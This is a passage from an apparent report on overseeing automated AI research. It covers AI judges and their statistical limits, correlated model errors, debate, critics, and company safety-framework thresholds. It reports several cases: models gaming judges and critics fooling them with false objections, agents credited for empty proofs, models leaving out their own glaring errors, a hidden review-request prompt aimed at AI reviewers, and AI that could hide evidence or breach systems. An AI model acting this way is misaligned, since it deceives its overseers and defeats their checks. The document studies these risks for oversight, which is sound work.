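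One agent sent the organisers a technical report with a proposed fix. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) points out that people read the complaints only after the experiment ended. In an unattended loop, a complaint about the scoring should automatically pause the run and alert the person on call, because a reviewer who checks the log in the morning can't respond within 27 minutes.

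## Telling when people can no longer verify the results

The person on call can act on a complaint about the scoring only if they can work out whether it is right. A supervised loop therefore needs at least one check that is independent of the loop and that people have good reason to trust. The check is independent if the models in the loop didn't write it, can't alter it and are unlikely to make the same mistakes. People can have good reason to trust it because they have repeated it by hand on a sample or understand why it can't pass a bad result.

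In the overnight loop, the project's own tests meet both conditions as long as they run on a separate machine. Suppose that a year later agents write the repairs, the tests and the judge's instructions, and nobody on the team can say what a correct repair would do. The scores may still rise every week, but the team can't tell whether the models are getting better at repairs or only at scoring well. Chen and colleagues describe every self-improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement, and argue that the quality of that signal limits what the loop can achieve.

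A check can weaken even when no one tampers with it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test suite of 54 code folders whose quality scores served as ground truth. Human experts scored 15 of the folders, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. Every agent and judge in the project also came from one model family. The paper acknowledges both problems, but a judge's agreement with these scores is mostly agreement with another model.

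### From formal proof to a model's opinion of itself

Chen and colleagues rank checks by reliability in four levels:

| Level | Example | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | A proof checker confirms that a repaired sorting program sorts every possible list | The formal statement may differ from what people meant |
| Running and testing | The repaired program passes the project's tests | Tests cover only some cases |
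| Learned judge | An AI judge passes the explanation of the repair | The judge has limited ability, and models can learn to exploit its mistakes |
| The model's own signals | The model says it is 95% sure of its repair | Training on confidence rewards confident mistakes |

Less reliable checks cover more kinds of work. For example, a model can give a confidence rating for anything, including the clarity of an explanation, which a proof checker can't assess.

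The survey observes that self-improvement has been strongest where the checks are strongest, though it calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. AlphaEvolve and FunSearch, an earlier system that also searches for programs, rely on the top two levels. For the bottom level, the survey cites the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of change between revisions fell by 55%, and the models ended up mostly rewording what they had. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make the revisions change more again.

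There are exceptions. One method in the survey improved a model's mathematics, science and coding by having it filter its own solutions to unlabelled questions, and another improved code generation without a verifier. Such training may only bring out abilities the model already had, in which case the gains should eventually stop, but nobody has established where. The pattern could also be partly an illusion, because researchers can only demonstrate improvement where they can measure it, and better taste in research questions, for example, would be hard to measure.

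A fairer test changes how answers are checked while keeping the task the same. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. Accuracy on new questions peaked at 77.3% when a program rewarded answers that matched a reference answer, and at 72.6% when a weaker Gemini model judged the solutions.

This fits the ranking, but the gap is under five points. More worrying, the reward from the AI judge kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers, and a team without them wouldn't have known when to stop. The stronger check did worse in one respect, producing a larger gap between rewards on training questions and on new ones.

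Even the strongest check doesn't test whether the goal is right. As Chen and colleagues point out, the loop's measurements wouldn't reveal that the goal had become the wrong one, so someone outside the loop has to keep asking whether the goal still makes sense.

### Machine-checked and prose mathematics

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Some results were checked more than others, and OpenAI warned that some results without formal proofs might contain errors, as Chen reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (2026).

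The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting statements, among other changes. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure only covers what people noticed within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expects people to find more errors.

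A formal proof would have exposed the sign error immediately. In Lean, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. De Moura (2026) adds in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it independently, so they don't have to trust whoever wrote it. De Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of two mathematicians who resolved a $1,000 prize problem with a Lean proof that ChatGPT wrote for them.

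People still have to read the theorem, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. If the code defines a term incorrectly, the proof may have nothing to do with the original problem. The programs around the kernel also have to be sound, as DeepMind found when its agents got credit for empty proofs. But reading a one-page statement is far easier than following a hundred pages of argument.

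To check a prose proof, a person has to follow the argument. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result. An expert who spent a week on each of the 722 papers would need almost 14 years to read them all. Most AI research is closer to the prose papers than to the Lean proofs, because its claims have no formal statement for a computer to check.

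### Why AI labels save at most half of the human labels

Teams usually check work like this by having people label a random sample, and prediction-powered inference can combine those labels with many AI verdicts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, AI verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts the team collects.

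The proof has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The verdicts can remove at most a share ρ² of the random variation in the human estimate, and the number of labels needed falls in proportion:

labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without it

Dorner and colleagues then show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

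An example helps to see why. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100 of them. Even if the judge flags all 100 of the model's failures, its own 100 mistakes must then be false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. Other ways of making 100 mistakes are less useful still:

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Failures flagged | False alarms | ρ² | Human labels needed instead of 1,000 |
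| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All false alarms | 100 | 100 | 0.44 | 556 |
| Half false alarms, half missed failures | 50 | 50 | 0.20 | 802 |
| All missed failures | 0 | 0 | None | 1,000 |

All three judges are right 90% of the time, even though the last one passes everything. As failures become rarer, the largest possible saving approaches half.

The theorem assumes pass-or-fail scores, a random sample of human labels and a correction method that gives the right result on average. It also assumes that the judge is correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes. This upper limit is reasonable when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, but fails when judging is much easier. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

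The theorem does not at first apply to the earlier judge of repair explanations, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85. On a model with a pass rate of 72%, the judge agrees with people about 89% of the time and saves just over half of the human labels. If the model improves until it passes 95% of the time, the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same and its agreement with people rises to 90%, but it saves only about 23% of the labels. A team whose models keep improving will therefore need a better judge to keep its labelling costs from rising.

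In Dorner and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the savings were often well below the limit. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the savings exceeded half only when a leading model of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

They also describe a case in which a weak judge ranks models exactly backwards. Suppose the judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and a model scores a point whenever it gives the same answer. If the better models are right wherever the judge is right, they can only improve by correctly answering questions the judge gets wrong, and each of those answers loses them a point. The best model then gets the lowest score. A loop that used this score would treat progress beyond the judge's ability as failure and discard it.

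A team that only wants to know whether an update has made a model worse can save even more labels. According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), people only need to check cases where the old and new versions differ. If the versions differ in 10% of cases, people need about a tenth of the labels. An AI judge can help choose which of these cases people check. As long as every disagreement has some chance of being chosen, a bad judge will waste labels but won't invalidate the result. The method doesn't measure how good either version is.

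### Errors that models share

Another option is to add more judges. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

Suppose three AI judges each mark answers as correct or incorrect, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and nine such judges would reach 98%. If the judges all make mistakes on the same answers, the majority stays at 80% no matter how many there are. These judges also always agree, so their unanimous verdicts are right only 80% of the time, compared with 98% for three independent judges.

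Real models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even when different companies had built them.

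*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Sometimes all 37 chose the same wrong answer. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this agreement, since good models would then agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Such mistakes probably don't explain all of it, but a person should check these questions by hand before concluding that the models were wrong.

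Shared errors also distort judges' scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it counted the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated stronger models.

A team can measure how often two judges are wrong on the same questions by testing them on questions with known answers. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 15%, the second judge adds little.

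### Debate

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Each system has a reason to point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten little-known topics in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over a pair of statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. By design, about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, made no significant difference.

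The improvement is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, and people who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related questions that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Groups did better, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate was much less reliable with AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop may be due to chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges brought no significant gain. When similar models deliberated, a judge that disagreed with all the others changed its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

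Other results are more favorable to AI judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human and AI judges on disputed claims about COVID-19. After debates, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people. Debate also improved accuracy overall in this study, while a single adviser slightly lowered it.

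*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. In its version of debate, a strong model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic attacks or supports the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic's opinion to read.

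Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a team can test both conditions on problems with known answers before it relies on a critic. The team may not need a full debate, because Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique provided most of the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Debate can also be part of training. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both the solver and the critic, with the same weak judge as before. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap between the lone judge and the answer checker, and stayed near that level as training continued. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of argument made up for this.

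The method nearly failed in early trials because the judge favoured length, a familiar problem. The critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words stopped this, but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge with false objections.

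People can easily notice when a critic wins almost every case. Choosing the word limit that gives the most accurate results is harder, and the tasks where people most want to use debate would have no known correct answers to check against.

### AI critics and smaller pieces

People can also use an AI critic directly, letting it point out possible flaws and then deciding for themselves. Elasky and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2024 in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also invented problems. The 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. It is unclear which effect will be larger. In a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, debate did best at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

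A reviewer should probably write down a verdict before reading the critique, because a critique can sway people just as an AI judge's verdict can. The record also lets the team count how often critiques led reviewers to change a right verdict to a wrong one.

Splitting a task into parts that people can check is another old idea. Chen and colleagues mention BinEval, which replaces one overall verdict with a series of yes-or-no questions that people can audit separately. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their judges often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, and separate questions should help with this.

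But small errors add up. If an argument has 50 parts and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that its checker misses, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The parts also have to fit together. Someone who checked one of OpenAI's two dependent papers, taking the earlier construction as given, might have found nothing wrong with it. Someone also has to know what the parts should be, which is often the hardest thing about a research problem.

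### When AI systems prepare the evidence

All these methods depend on the reviewer seeing honest records. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, warns that once AI can automate or greatly accelerate research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. The policy recommends that developers then apply very high standards of evidence and carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the information the developers are relying on.

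This is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It is also hard to carry out. The same part of the policy describes a plan to collect logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, so another model may decide which suspicious logs a person sees.

AI agents can give people misleading evidence without intending to deceive them. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because they would lose reward for it. The article also reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 found glaring problems that the model hadn't mentioned but identified immediately when asked. An approver should therefore ask the agents directly what went wrong, and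 not assume there were no problems because a summary mentions none.

Safety research is especially hard to verify because it often has no clear correct answers. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public test of whether a model is fit to do this research independently. Models also tend to overrate research plans. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about the soundness of 1,099 research proposals.

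The material under review can also contain instructions for an AI reviewer, a risk that a human reader doesn't face. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a hidden request for a favourable review, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph around them. Nick Brown, who looks for such prompts, found the request, and the publisher retracted the paper. An agent could leave similar text in a log or a code comment for the model that reviews its work.

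The best protection is to keep a way of checking the evidence without relying on the models. A reviewer can pick an important number from a summary, trace it back to logs that the agents couldn't edit, and have a person rerun the experiment that produced it. This is slow, so reviewers can only do it for a few results, and the agents shouldn't know in advance which ones.

### Signs that a loop has passed this point

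None of these signs proves that the results are wrong, but each suggests that people are accepting them on trust:

- Models write a growing share of the "ground truth", or nobody can say which labels came from people.
- The training judge's scores keep rising while fresh human labels show no gain.
- The model's pass rate has caught up with the judge's rate of agreement with people, and the team has neither a better judge nor more human labels.
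- Reviewers miss planted flaws of a kind they used to catch.
- Qualified people who grade the same work separately agree no more often than chance, even after the team has clarified the criteria.
- Judges from different companies are unanimous on test questions that they all get wrong.
- The critic wins almost every debate, or the longer argument usually wins.
- The people who approve a result can't explain it, reproduce it or trace it to the original logs without help from the models that produced it.
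- Reviewers no longer overrule the AI judge, and they read only its summaries.
- Serious errors pass every internal check, and the team hears about them from customers or other outsiders.
- Nobody can name a finding that would make the team reject the new model.

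## Writing thresholds for automated AI research into safety frameworks

A team can watch for these signs in its own loop, but a company with hundreds of loops also has to decide when its research as a whole has become too automated for its current safeguards. Several large developers have set this point in advance in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which they define dangerous levels of ability, called capability thresholds, and describe what they will do when a model reaches one. Most thresholds concern weapons or hacking, where the main worry is what customers or thieves might do with a model, but the threshold for automated AI research mostly concerns the developer's own work.

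### Why automated research counts as a danger in itself

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives speed as a central reason for having a threshold for automated AI research. If AI accelerates AI research enough, every other threat in the policy could develop very quickly. A company that used to have a year to prepare safeguards for the next model's biology skills might then have only a few months. When Anthropic added its first such threshold in October 2024, it also saw the threshold as an early warning that AI might soon automate research in other fields. The current text mentions energy, robotics and weapons development, where a sudden lead could upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, because they are probably strongest there and their abilities are easier to assess.

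Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement because it could bring useful abilities sooner but also make AI systems harder to control. A model that does much of the work inside an AI company could influence both its successor's training and the evidence about whether the successor is safe. Anthropic covers this danger in a separate category, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which can apply long before models replace researchers.

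Theft is also a risk, because anyone who stole such a model could use it to do the work of a research staff. Anthropic therefore recommends security roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute, which should stop most routine operations by the most capable state hackers. Filters on the public product do little to prevent theft or sabotage from inside the company, so models that reach these thresholds need different safeguards from those used against misuse by customers.

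### The current wording

Anthropic's policy is now at version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. OpenAI's framework is older, and the company announced a rewrite in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. OpenAI said it needed a broader approach but gave no new threshold. It had not published a replacement by early December, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still uses the existing self-improvement category. The second version, from April 2025, therefore still applies.

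OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union. It did not replace the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it released the new document. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

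Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, but the table gives the levels for machine-learning research from the September 2025 version.

| Framework | What triggers the threshold | Point of comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, replacement test | Models could replace all research scientists and research engineers at up to five times the cost | Anthropic's own staff |
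| Anthropic, acceleration test | AI progress doubles in pace, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Both the expected pace and the fastest extended pace without much help from AI |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Human researchers |
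| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generation of model improvement takes one fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | The human team |

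For both Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical level, meeting either of the two tests is enough.

### Replacing the research staff

Anthropic's replacement test depends on what models could do, so the company could meet it without dismissing anyone. If its researchers and engineers cost $1 billion a year, models could cost up to $5 billion for the same work and still meet the test. This margin makes the threshold easier to reach, which is sensible because a model's running costs can fall quickly once it can do a job.

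The requirement to replace the *entire* staff, however, makes Anthropic's threshold harder to meet. Suppose models could do everything except choose which large training runs to start. They might do 95% of the work, with people approving results they no longer had time to check, and still not meet the threshold. DeepMind's automation level is narrower but ambiguous, since "any team" could mean one team or every team. If it means one team, a model might reach that level years before it meets Anthropic's threshold.

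A model can reach OpenAI's High level by helping researchers enough, without replacing any of them. How much it helps depends partly on how well they use it. The fixed 2024 baseline is useful because researchers who already have excellent AI assistants might gain little from a new model, even though the total help since 2024 could be very large. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, judges this threshold low enough because models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

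### How a 9-fold gain becomes an 81-fold gain

Anthropic explains its acceleration test with a small calculation. Suppose that in a normal year, a developer triples the computing power it uses for training, and better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as effective. The combined gain, which Anthropic calls an "effective scaleup", is:

3 × 3 = 9

Twice the pace means making two normal years of progress in one:

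9 × 9 = 81

Doubling the pace therefore squares the yearly gain. An 18-fold gain, twice the normal ninefold gain, would mean progress at only about 1.3 times the normal pace.

The test is especially demanding if computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, because algorithms then have to supply all the extra progress. Computing power contributes a factor of 3 towards the required 81, so algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. The same calculation gives a rough sense of OpenAI's fivefold pace, although OpenAI doesn't define progress in these terms.

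| Pace of progress | Yearly gain | Share due to algorithms if computing power triples | Normal years of algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 9-fold | 3-fold | 1 |
| Double (Anthropic) | 81-fold | 27-fold | 3 |
| Five times (OpenAI) | 59,049-fold | 19,683-fold | 9 |

A company can't meet the acceleration test just by making its researchers twice as productive. As Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

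The pace must also be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It only has to be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. But the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

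### Changes in Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has revised this threshold several times:

| Version | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Split it into two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy and described acceleration as making two years of 2018–2024 progress in one |
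| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified that "double" refers to progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Ruled out cases in which AI tools only keep progress from slowing |

Suppose progress would have fallen to 3-fold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at 9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Under version 3.4, this doesn't count. Anthropic argues that the trend might continue, with AI's contribution making up for a slowdown elsewhere.

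That is a reasonable way to define the start of the explosive acceleration Anthropic wants the threshold to detect. It works less well for detecting a loss of human control. AI could do nearly all the research while overall progress stayed steady, and neither of Anthropic's tests would apply as long as a few people were still needed. The separate category for misaligned AI covers some of this gap, because it depends on how much a company relies on its models and what they can access.

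The loss of the entry-level threshold is a bigger change than the later clarifications. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. In version 3.0 of the policy, released two weeks later, the lowest threshold is now replacing all research staff or doubling the pace of progress, though Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more measurable thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. The new policy removed a warning point when it was becoming relevant, although the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic removed it because its models were approaching it.

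### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, as an example of a generation of improvement. At five times the 2024 pace, a comparable step would take about four weeks. OpenAI would have to sustain this pace for several months to meet the threshold.

The other route to Critical, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could apply before any such acceleration. It is close to the automated AI researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, pairs that goal with finding ways for people to stay in the self-improvement loop. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned of the risks and said he hopes for a slowdown. An automated researcher need not be superhuman,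 so the goal and the threshold aren't identical, but OpenAI needs to define the boundary between them well before reaching it.

### Meta and other developers

Not every company has a threshold for automated AI research. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, but not automated research. Amazon's framework, from the same month, set a threshold for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft's framework included AI research among the expert tasks the company would track under "advanced autonomy". xAI's August 2025 framework dealt with loss of control, but mainly by testing how often its models were dishonest.

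### What has to follow

Anthropic's policy lists what the company plans to do about automated research whether or not its competitors do the same:

- Pursue ambitious and possibly unconventional security projects, to protect its models against the best-resourced attackers in the world.
- Achieve what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, by keeping central logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with Claude's published constitution.
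- Assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings and testing whether its own audits can catch problems.
- Become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to look for them.
- Publish Risk Reports on the status and notable findings of this work, with a review by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party.

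The central logs would matter most for the loops described in earlier sections. If agents start thousands of experiments a week, investigators need one complete record of who or what started each one, and when. A log that covers all critical work also makes gaps easier to spot. But the policy doesn't define "critical", and a missing experiment is hard to notice if nobody classified it as critical.

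Anthropic's public safety roadmap contains goals that the company describes as targets for grading its progress rather than hard commitments. Anthropic has already replaced one of them. In April it said it had launched the planned security projects and would set more detailed goals for them.

The policy also recommends that every frontier developer at this threshold be able to argue convincingly that outsiders, including state-backed teams, would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. The same standard applies to insiders with the highest level of access, and the policy explicitly includes the company's chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. These industry-wide recommendations are far stricter than Anthropic's own plans, and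 Anthropic can't commit to following them alone. The February rewrite, which separated the recommendations from the plans, also dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if its own safeguards fell short.

OpenAI ties its measures more directly to the thresholds. A model that reaches High in self-improvement requires strong security controls. At Critical, safeguards must also cover development, since a model could cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified what those safeguards should be. Under the 2025 text, the firm default is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified them. This postpones the most important decision until a time when the company may be under great pressure to continue.

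DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. In September 2025 it extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels for machine-learning research. This matters because a company could otherwise automate its research with a model it never releases. Anthropic's reporting rules also cover internal models. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research poses significantly greater risk than earlier ones.

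### Who decides

At Anthropic, staff experts write the risk assessment and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They must report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and both must approve the assessment if the case for continuing relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

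The same two officers also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. An officer who finds a threshold awkward to apply can therefore suggest rewording it. Anthropic limits this conflict of interest by publishing every revision and paying for an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year. The review checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusion.

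At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. This could be a better check than the annual review, because employees know about experiments that outside reviewers might not think to ask about.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews test results and recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. The leaders make the final decision about safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI stated that the group had determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini, the first models released under the 2025 framework, reached High in any category.

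### Late, self-certified and hard to measure

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes three objections to the Critical level. One is that the fivefold test comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before it applies. The arithmetic is roughly right, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would bring 35 months of 2024 progress. Anthropic's test requires only twice the normal pace, and it can apply when the company either sees or expects a doubling.

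The superhuman-agent test could trigger OpenAI's threshold earlier, so the delay isn't inevitable. But OpenAI doesn't say which research tasks the agent must do better than people, or how much better. A company could keep saying the test hadn't been met by finding some part of research where the agent was still only as good as its staff.

Even a doubling of the pace would be hard to recognise quickly. In the 9-fold example, three months of progress would be about 1.7-fold at the normal pace and 3-fold at double the pace. One unusually good model, or a competitor's delayed release, could produce a difference of that size. Anthropic would need either a longer record or direct evidence of what AI was contributing, and by the time it had either, the models developed at the faster pace would already be in use.

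Critics of self-certification complain that OpenAI judges its own progress. In the system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Since then, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) has announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company, with rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI describes their task as evaluating alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is different from deciding whether a model has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

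Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. The company must get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't assess the conclusion. A model counts as highly capable only when Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed it, the rule doesn't require a review. The trust can still request one, but it doesn't have to.

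The objection about measurement is probably the hardest to answer. OpenAI doesn't define a generation of improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how long "several months" is. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a risk only if it is measurable, among other criteria, so OpenAI fails its own standard here. OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, has separate sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but its only section on self-improvement tests is for the High level.

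The critique proposes a simpler rule, which is to stop when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. This horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The rule would be easier to enforce because outsiders could apply it without knowing how fast the company's research was going. It would also leave less room for argument afterward. But evaluators would need many tasks that take people weeks or months, and a high score wouldn't show whether the model was speeding up research in practice. The rule would work better as an early trigger for an independent investigation than as a complete definition of dangerous automation.

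### The case for flexible wording

Companies have some good reasons not to write every test into their frameworks. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in 2024, arguing that fixed tests might miss new risks or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it had found that the shorter interval made staff prioritise frequent tests over better ones. For future safeguards, Anthropic now prefers to require a convincing argument for safety, because detailed lists of controls proved too rigid.

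Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a related provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

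The argument about changing tests is convincing for the choice of evaluations and safeguards, which should improve as people learn more. It is less convincing for words like "several months", which OpenAI could define today and revise later if necessary. The competition argument might justify different responses to a threshold, but it doesn't affect whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has at least explained its revisions, and says the threshold has been hard to turn into a practical test.

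OpenAI's monitoring rules, which apply to models at least as capable as its existing model Sol, are more practical. Staff can compare a new model with one they already have, without first predicting whether it could cause a fivefold acceleration. But they can still misjudge the new model's capabilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face, and that Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. A rule for automated research could reduce that risk by treating a new model as over the threshold until tests show otherwise.

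## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

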